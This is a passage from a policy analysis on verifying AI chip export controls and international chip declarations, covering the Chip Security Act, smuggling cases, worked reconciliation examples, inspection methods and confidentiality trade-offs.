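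The rules were still changing in 2026. In June, the Commerce Department announced that it had closed a possible loophole that allowed exports of advanced chips through third countries to countries under a US arms embargo, according to Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a Chinese-language news item that draws on NBC. *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* (Mollenkamp, 2026) describes a campaign in November by some members of Congress for tighter limits on chip exports and more oversight of the department.

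BIS would also need more staff to read the additional reports. The administration has requested $450 million for the agency in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think even this would not fully close its resource gap. They suggest using language models to review much of the paperwork.

### The Chip Security Act

A bill before Congress, the Chip Security Act, could create the missing record of where exported chips are. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. By November, it was one of three chip-security bills that lawmakers were considering for the annual defense bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Negotiators expected to release the defense bill's final text in December.

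The act would require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that helps verify whether anyone has illegally diverted them. The Commerce Department would decide whether the mechanism is an inspection, a statement from the company or a signal from the chip. A signal would be more useful to an inspectorate than a company's statement, because it would be new evidence, while the statement would only repeat what the buyer claimed.

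A trusted server can limit where a chip might be by sending it a message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km from the server. A slow reply proves little because the network may be busy. The method also reveals little while a chip is in a crate or a warehouse, as Avellar and Grunewald point out, so a buyer could leave a hidden stockpile switched off.

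The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement the requirements. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Three security companies also support the act, but they develop location technology and would profit from it.

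Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the committee's version calls for "periodic" inspections instead of random ones, which could give owners time to move chips before inspectors arrive. The word allows surprise visits but doesn't require them. Rehman also criticizes the deadlines. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to introduce the requirement, so if the bill became law at the end of 2026, exporters could ship chips without the mechanism until the end of 2027.

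Even a working mechanism might not produce a count for each country, because the bill's purpose is to detect chips in forbidden destinations. A signal could show that a chip was not in China without showing whether it was in Malaysia or Singapore. An inspectorate comparing national declarations would need to know which country the chip was in.

### A diversion that the records would have missed

On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Both could be true, since a buyer can move chips after a legal sale.

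Senators also asked about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). In 2024, the Commerce Department began examining whether Megaspeed had routed Nvidia chips to China, and the case later moved to the Justice Department. Most of this account comes from unnamed officials, and there were no public charges as of December 1, 2026, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Nvidia's invoices could confirm what it sold to Megaspeed, but not whether the chips later went to China.

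In March 2026, the Justice Department charged three men with conspiring to smuggle servers containing AI chips to China. All three had ties to the server maker Super Micro, and one was an executive there. Sputnik puts the value of the servers and other technology at $2.5 billion. If all of that had been spent on eight-chip servers at $300,000 each, it would have bought about 67,000 chips.

According to Avellar and Grunewald's summary of the indictment, the men had already shipped the real servers to China when inspectors came to check the hardware. They set up non-working dummy servers with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. During the inspection, one defendant pretended to be an assistant from the data center's local law firm. A court would still have to test these accusations.

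Suppose the servers had first gone to a data center in country B, and that both B and China had to declare their AI chips. If the men had deceived B's government as well, the records would have looked like this:

| Record | What it would have shown | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Server maker's sales record | Servers sold to a customer in B | The sale took place, but the servers did not stay |
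| B's import record | Servers arrived in B | They arrived and later left |
| B's national declaration | Servers in the data center | Dummies stood in their place |
| Inspectors' count | Expected number of servers, with the right stickers | The inspectors had counted dummies |
| China's national declaration | No such servers | The servers were in China |

The sales records would have matched both declarations, because B declared the servers listed there in the vendor's records and China left out servers that no vendor had recorded selling to it. Comparing serial numbers would not have helped, because the dummies had stickers with the right serial numbers. China's declaration would have been false if its government knew about the servers, but inspectors would have had no reason to question it from the comparison.

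Inspectors could have discovered the dummies by switching them on. Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing whether equipment works, examining labels for tampering, and checking visitors' and hosts' credentials against a list submitted in advance. They also suggest asking owners at short notice to send back randomly chosen chips, which an owner could not do if the "chips" were only plastic cases with stickers.

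## A worked comparison of vendor sales with a national chip declaration

In an invented example, chip vendors report shipping 500,000 AI chips to country B in a calendar year, and B declares that it received 430,000. The gap is 70,000 chips, or 14 percent of the vendors' figure. Honest causes could explain about 62,000 of them, leaving about 8,000 for inspectors to investigate. But more than half of the 62,000 depends on how long deliveries take, and if they took one week longer than the example assumes, the delay would explain the remaining 8,000 too.

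The example also assumes that the vendors list the country they shipped the chips to, which may not be the country of the billing address or the customer's headquarters.

### From 70,000 chips to 8,000

| Step | Chips | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors' shipments to B this year | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Left this year, still on the way on December 31 | −61,000 | 439,000 |
| Left last year, arrived this year | +24,000 | 463,000 |
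| Passed through B to another country | −15,000 | 448,000 |
| Two-chip boards that B counted as one chip | −10,000 | 438,000 |
| B's declaration | | 430,000 |
| Unexplained | | 8,000 |

The first two adjustments are for timing, and together they explain 37,000 chips.

The next 15,000 chips went to a distributor in a free trade zone in B, who resold them to a buyer in country C. The vendors did not know about the resale and recorded B as the destination, but B counts only chips that clear its customs. If C also has to declare its chips, inspectors can check whether 15,000 more arrived there than the vendors shipped to C.

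The last adjustment corrects a counting mistake. The vendors shipped 10,000 boards with two chips each and reported 20,000 chips. An official in B counted the boards as chips and reported 10,000.

Chips that stop between two countries can far outnumber those in the example. About 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in Hong Kong in November 2026 because Beijing was withholding approval for large-scale imports, according to two unnamed people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). A vendor might list these chips under China while mainland customs had no record of them. An agreement would need a rule on who declares such chips, or a stockpile larger than B's yearly imports could be missing from every declaration.

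B could also misuse these explanations. If it had hidden 10,000 chips, it could claim to have sent 25,000 on to C when it had sent only 15,000, much as Iran and Iraq hid materials by exaggerating their losses. Inspectors should therefore subtract only what they can confirm using someone else's records.

### How growing sales create a timing gap

Suppose every delivery takes one month. The vendors count chips that leave in December in this year's shipments, but B counts them in next year's imports. With steady sales, these chips would be one-twelfth of the year's shipments, or about 8 percent. B would also count the same number of chips from the previous December in this year's imports, so the delay would not create a gap between the two totals.

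They do not cancel out when sales are growing. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was doubling about every nine months. If the number of chips shipped to B grew as fast, December would be the busiest month of the year. For a delivery time of L months and a doubling time of D months, the share of the year's shipments still on the way at year-end is:

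**share in transit = (1 − 2^(−L/D)) / (1 − 2^(−12/D))**

With L = 1 and D = 9, this is 0.074 divided by 0.603, or about 12 percent of the 500,000 chips, which is 61,000. Shipments a year earlier were smaller by a factor of 2^(12/9), or about 2.5, so 24,000 chips arrived from the previous December's shipments. The net timing gap is 37,000 chips.

Epoch AI's estimate is for computing power, though, while B and the vendors count chips. The number of chips often grows more slowly, because each generation is more powerful than the last. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 65 percent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while their total computing power doubled. By contrast, the number of Nvidia chips in Epoch AI's sales data rose by 55 percent between the first and third quarters of 2024 but their computing power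 by only 46 percent, because a growing share were H20s, a much weaker model.

The timing gap for 500,000 chips therefore depends on two uncertain numbers:

| Doubling time | Delivery time | In transit at year-end | Arrived from last year | Net gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 1 month | 42,000 | 42,000 | 0 |
| 18 months | 1 month | 51,000 | 32,000 | 19,000 |
| 12 months | 1 month | 56,000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
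| 9 months | 1 month | 61,000 | 24,000 | 37,000 |
| 9 months | 2 months | 118,000 | 47,000 | 71,000 |

If deliveries took two months, timing alone would explain slightly more than the whole gap of 70,000 chips. Each extra week of delivery time would add about 8,000 chips to the gap. An inspectorate that only estimated the delivery time could not tell whether B was hiding 8,000 chips or had a week's delay at its port.

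The delay would be longer if B counted chips only once they were running. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* allows for a lag between when Nvidia records a sale and when OpenAI can use the chips. Real shipments do not grow smoothly. If one company in B ordered 100,000 chips for a new data center and they all left the vendor in December, the formula would greatly underestimate the gap.

The problem is worse the first time B declares its total stock. The vendors would add up everything they had ever shipped to B, and B would count everything it held. The 24,000 chips that left in the previous December would now be in both totals, so they would no longer offset the 61,000 chips still in transit. All 61,000 would be missing from B's declaration, even if B counted perfectly.

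### What an alarm is worth

Suppose an inspectorate compares 1,000 declarations with vendors' records, 50 of the declarations conceal chips, and concealment always causes a discrepancy. Most declarations of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals disagree with the trading partner's. If 70 percent of the 950 honest chip declarations also disagreed with the vendors' records, inspectors would have 715 discrepancies to investigate, 665 of them false alarms. A discrepancy would raise the probability of concealment only from 5 to 7 percent.

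If only 1 in 29 honest declarations disagreed, as with Schedule 1 chemicals in 2023, there would be about 33 false alarms. Then 50 of 83 discrepancies would involve concealment, or 60 percent. The general formula is:

**P(concealment, given a discrepancy) = pc / (pc + (1 − p)h)**

Here p is the share of declarations that conceal chips, c is the probability that concealment causes a discrepancy, and h is the share of honest declarations with a discrepancy.

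The value of p is invented. If it were 1 percent, the probability of concealment given a discrepancy would be 23 percent at the lower error rate, instead of 60 percent. The two error rates come from transfers of chemicals, so the rate for a country's yearly chip total might be very different. The calculation also ignores the size of the discrepancy, although a discrepancy of 100,000 chips should worry inspectors more than one of 100.

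The least realistic assumption is that concealment always causes a discrepancy. A government that plans to hide chips has every reason to get them in a way that leaves no trace in the vendors' records. Suppose only half of the 50 concealing governments have a discrepancy:

| | 70% of honest declarations disagree | 1 in 29 disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment always causes a discrepancy: probability after a discrepancy | 7% | 60% |
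| Concealment always causes a discrepancy: probability after a match | 0% | 0% |
| Concealment causes one half the time: probability after a discrepancy | 3.6% | 43% |
| Concealment causes one half the time: probability after a match | 8% | 2.7% |

At the higher error rate, a match would be more suspicious than a discrepancy, because dishonest governments' figures would match the vendors' more often than honest governments' would. An inspectorate could not reasonably target the countries whose figures match, so it would do better to reduce honest errors first. At the lower rate, a discrepancy is still a strong warning, and a match is mildly reassuring.

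### The same year with better records

Suppose vendors ship the same chips under stricter reporting rules. Vendors and importers report each shipment instead of a yearly total, and both list every chip's identifier. Both use a cut-off date of December 31, and vendors separately list shipments still in transit on that date.

| Cause of the gap | With yearly totals | With the stricter rules |
|---|---|---|
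| 61,000 chips in transit | Inspectors estimate the number | Vendors list the shipments, and inspectors look for receipts in January |
| 24,000 chips from last year | Inspectors estimate the number | January's receipts match December's shipments |
| 15,000 chips that went on to C | B offers an explanation | C reports receiving chips with the same identifiers |
| 10,000 two-chip boards | B offers an explanation | Each chip has its own identifier |
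| 8,000 unexplained chips | Inspectors have only a number | Inspectors have a list of chips and their last known shipments |

The list might have more than 8,000 entries. Suppose the vendors shipped 11,000 chips for which B reported no receipt, while B declared 3,000 chips that no vendor had shipped there. The yearly totals differed by only 8,000 because the 3,000 extra chips offset part of the 11,000. Inspectors can now ask B where the 11,000 are and where it got the 3,000, which may have come from a second-hand dealer or a smuggler.

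The stricter rules would not stop a data center from copying the packing list without opening the crate. Inspectors should therefore open some crates on arrival to check that the identifiers on the receipt belong to the chips inside.

### Two ways to cheat

In the first evasion, a company in country C pays for 20,000 chips, but the vendor ships them straight to B. B leaves them out of its declaration, and C truthfully declares none because it never received them.

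If the inspectorate used billing addresses and checked only B, it would see nothing wrong, because the vendor listed the sale under C. If it also checked C, it would find 20,000 chips that C had apparently bought but not received. It could then ask the vendor for the delivery address and learn that the chips went to B. With shipment reports, it would not need to check C, because the vendor's report would name B as the destination and B would have filed no receipt.

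The buyer could make the diversion harder to detect by giving the vendor a false delivery address in C and diverting the crates on the way. Even the shipment report would then list C as the destination, and the only sign of the diversion would be the missing receipt from C. If C had not joined the agreement, or its government filed a false receipt, the inspectorate would miss the diversion.

In the second evasion, a vendor sells 20,000 chips to B, and neither side reports the sale.

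| What inspectors compare | Billed to C but shipped to B | Neither side reports |
|---|---|---|
| Billing totals for B only | Missed | Missed |
| Billing totals for every country | Caught, if C reports honestly | Missed |
| Shipment reports with identifiers | Caught, if the vendor knew the true destination or C reports honestly | Missed |

Comparing the two sides' reports cannot reveal the second sale, however detailed the reports are. Inspectors would need other evidence, such as the foundry's production records or a building's electricity use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes in-person inspections of facilities that use unusually large amounts of power. An Nvidia H100 can draw 700 watts, so 20,000 of them would need 14 megawatts. According to Epoch AI, a whole data center typically draws about twice as much as its chips,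 which would bring the total to about 28 megawatts. That would be hard to hide in one building, but B could spread the chips over 20 buildings at 1.4 megawatts each, or keep them in a warehouse until it needed them.

Real customs data contain a large mismatch that may come from smuggling. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 85,000 chips if it were all spent on eight-chip servers at $300,000 each. Shipments through Hong Kong could explain part of such a gap without smuggling, since Malaysia might record Hong Kong as the destination while China recorded Malaysia as the origin.

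Smugglers do have a reason to deceive Malaysian customs, because Malaysia began requiring permits in 2025 to ship US-origin AI chips. In one case, someone falsely declared servers with AI chips as electric components before re-exporting them, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). At the same assumed price, that shipment would have contained only about 40 servers.

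In the Malaysian trade data, the importer's records were more complete than the exporter's, perhaps because the buyers were breaking American rules and not Chinese ones. If a treaty limited China's own stock of chips, the Chinese government might want to leave such imports out of its records, and the mismatch with the exporter's records would disappear.

Outsiders can sometimes find diversion in other public documents. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit research group in Washington, found a consistent pattern of chip movements in government records and trade data. It used six months of government records and counted only chips the documents explicitly mentioned, so it thinks its findings almost certainly understate the problem.

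### How large a gap to tolerate

An inspectorate has to decide which gaps are too small to pursue. With a tolerance of 2 percent on 500,000 chips, it would not pursue gaps of up to 10,000, including B's unexplained 8,000, which could fill 1,000 servers. If shipments kept doubling every nine months, they would reach 8 million a year after three years, and the same tolerance would allow 160,000 missing chips.

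A fixed number of chips, like the OPCW's fixed weights, would be a better limit, because the harm hidden chips could do does not depend on how many other chips the country has. The limit could be a small fraction of the number needed for whatever the agreement forbids.

That limit should probably be set in computing power, even though inspectors count chips. Epoch AI converts each chip model into an equivalent number of H100s. By its figures, a gap of 8,000 H20s equals about 1,200 H100s, while a gap of 8,000 of Google's TPUv7 chips equals about 18,000. An inspectorate that treated the two gaps alike would waste effort on the first or take the second too lightly. The conversion uses each chip's theoretical speed, so it only roughly reflects what the chips can do in practice.

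Governments could exploit a fixed tolerance. If B knew that inspectors ignored gaps below 5,000 chips, it could hide 4,900 a year, or 24,500 over five years. The inspectorate could prevent this by carrying each year's unexplained chips forward and applying the tolerance to the running total.

If both sides reported identifiers, the inspectorate would not need a tolerance to decide whether the reports match, because it could check whether each chip has a receipt. It would still need a limit to decide when to send inspectors, since one lost chip would not justify a trip to another country.

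Without the vendors' own records, inspectors could not detect even the original gap of 70,000 chips, because public estimates are too imprecise. Most of Epoch AI's 90 percent intervals for chip sales extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction from the central estimate. For an estimate of 500,000 chips, the interval would run from about 333,000 to 750,000, and B's declaration of 430,000 would be well within it.

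### Who may ask, and how quickly

At present, the supplier's government asks most of the questions. In 2025 the United States asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips entering the country, Malaysia's trade minister told the Financial Times (Fortune, 2025). In November 2026, a Malaysian deputy minister told parliament that the government would review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, with help from customs and enforcement agencies (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026). Malaysia was also working with Singapore and the United States to stop smuggling.

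Malaysia has a strong reason to cooperate, because American export controls could cut off its data centers. A country that made its own chips, or saw the United States as a rival, might refuse to answer. It might also suspect that Washington was using the questions to learn about its military. An international inspectorate would be more likely to get answers if every member had agreed to reply and the same rules applied to vendors and buyers.

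The inspectorate would need the right to question both B and the vendors. If it could question only B, it could not find out whether a vendor had entered the wrong destination. Vendors are private companies, so the inspectorate might have to go through their governments, which would take longer. A treaty could instead require governments to let the inspectorate contact vendors directly about particular shipments.

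Even an inquiry that finds nothing can be expensive for a country. Teoh (2026) reports in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that, as the smuggling investigation and possible US controls unsettled Malaysia's data center industry, banking executives said about half of all financing deals for upcoming projects had stalled. If most discrepancies had innocent causes, an inspectorate that announced each one could seriously harm countries that had done nothing wrong. It should keep its first questions confidential and name a country publicly only if the answers are inadequate.

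Chip inspectors also need faster answers than nuclear inspectors get about equipment. In the nuclear case, almost seven months can pass between a shipment and the importer's confirmation. If chip sales doubled every nine months, monthly shipments would grow by about 70 percent during that wait. Both sides could be required to report each month's shipments within 15 days of the month's end, and governments could have 30 days to correct a wrong code or supply a missing form.

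A request to show that a particular chip is still in the country should have a deadline much shorter than 30 days, because that would be enough time to bring the chip back from abroad. Avellar and Grunewald suggest giving owners 24 to 48 hours to send back a chip that inspectors ask for. If the owner misses the deadline, inspectors should be able to visit without first exchanging more letters.

### Keeping commercial secrets

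Vendors will not want competitors to know who bought what. The US government already keeps export filings secret for commercial and national security reasons, and governments may be just as protective of their own chip totals.

Checking only samples of the sales records, as in the superintelligence treaty proposal, would protect more secrets but leave inspectors dependent on the government that holds the full set. If 8,000 of 500,000 chips were missing, inspectors who saw 1 percent of the records might learn that some were missing but would not get a list of them.

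A better compromise might be to give inspectors a record of every shipment but only some details about each. They would need the chip identifiers and models, the dates, and the destination, but not the price. They would need the customer's name only if a shipment failed to match. In the example, vendors would have to disclose more only for the chips without two matching reports.

The parties could also replace each identifier with a code. If both sides used the same secret key, the inspectorate's computer could match the codes without revealing which chips they stood for. A code made without a key would give little protection, because someone who knew the format of the serial numbers could try every possible one. Even with a key, the inspectorate would learn how many chips B had bought, which may be what B most wants to hide.

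### Finding the missing chips

Suppose inspectors ask about the 11,000 chips with no receipt. B replies that 9,000 are in a data center whose operator forgot to file, and that the other 2,000 went to a reseller that has since closed.

A corrected form would make the reports agree about the 9,000, but it would not prove that the chips were there. Inspectors could visit the data center and check 60 of the 9,000 identifiers, picked at random. If 5 percent of the chips were missing or fake, the sample would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only 1 percent were, the chance would fall to 45 percent, so inspectors would need a bigger sample to rule out small losses.

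Because dummy equipment can carry real serial numbers, Avellar and Grunewald suggest a stronger test, in which inspectors switch on a chip and confirm its identity using the unique cryptographic key inside it. This takes longer, so they recommend reading the serial numbers first and then using the key to confirm.

Inspectors could also have the operator send in the chosen chips. Under Avellar and Grunewald's proposal for US export controls, the chips would go to a nearby embassy, consulate or trade office. Data centers already remove chips for repairs. In a study of 1,056 AI chips at a US supercomputing center, staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, a data center with 9,000 chips would replace about 40 a year. Sending in 60 chips once would therefore be a noticeable but manageable burden, and inspectors could lend the operator replacements.

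Researchers disagree about how well this would work. Avellar and Grunewald rate return requests as highly effective. But a study at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found that mail-in inspections are not secure enough, as one of its researchers, Jacob Feldgoise, explains in an interview in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). The embassy would have to detect a chip with a swapped label or a convincing replica. Checking the key inside each chip would address much of this concern, unless someone had copied the key. An international inspectorate would also need somewhere other than an American embassy to receive the chips.

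CSET compared five kinds of location check and found that only physical inspections and timed signals to a trusted server currently met all its requirements. In all of more than 10 million simulated scenarios, the signals detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections did. Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of servers, plus less than $1 million to develop the software.

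This takes few enough resources that all 9,000 chips could be checked regularly, and inspectors could visit when something looked wrong. But the owner could delay replies to obscure a chip's location, or use very fast private connections to make it appear to be elsewhere. An adversary that took over one of the servers could fake the measurements. Both sets of researchers therefore also see a role for inspections.

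The 2,000 chips from the closed reseller are harder to check because there is no building to visit. Inspectors could look for the reseller's invoices, question its former customers, and test whether any of the chips responded to a signal. If that failed, the inspectorate should keep the identifiers on a list of missing chips instead of accepting B's explanation. Vendors could then look for those chips in hardware sent in for repair, and inspectors could look for them at other sites.

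Regular checks might prevent some of these cases. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes checking the location and owner of randomly chosen chips, from manufacture to destruction. Inspectors who began following a chip before its first sale would have a better chance of noticing a doubtful reseller while it was still in business.

### Too many chips and too few makers

Critics object that chips are too numerous and too easy to move for this to work. Nuclear inspectors deal with large cylinders and a limited number of plants, while a server holding eight AI chips fits in a van. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* notes that it is hard to account for millions of individual chips at every stage of the supply chain. Hoefer (2025) argues in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that the Chip Security Act's plan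 to track every advanced AI chip is not currently viable and could do more harm than good.

Vendors ship chips in bulk, which makes the large number of chips easier to handle. In the example, 500,000 chips would fill 62,500 eight-chip servers. If an average shipment had 100 servers, there would be 625 shipments and 1,250 reports for the year. The IAEA already handles about 900,000 transactions a year. A computer can compare the identifiers within each shipment, so staff would only have to check those that failed to match.

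Only a few vendors would have to report their sales. Nvidia's chips account for more than 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, and Google's and Amazon's chips account for much of the rest. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together owned 71 percent of this computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. These companies have large accounting departments and would struggle to hide a big data center from their own staff.

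This answers the objection about numbers well, but the objection about movement less well. If the five companies owned 71 percent of the chips in B, the other 145,000 would belong to smaller firms, some of which would have bought them through resellers. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, even though almost all AI chips come from a handful of designers. Feldgoise points out that each sale between the designer and the final user is another opportunity for smuggling.

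Inspectors could respond by checking large owners with small random samples and spending most of their visits on smaller owners. They would have to vary this pattern, because a government that knew they rarely visited the largest data centers might hide its chips there.
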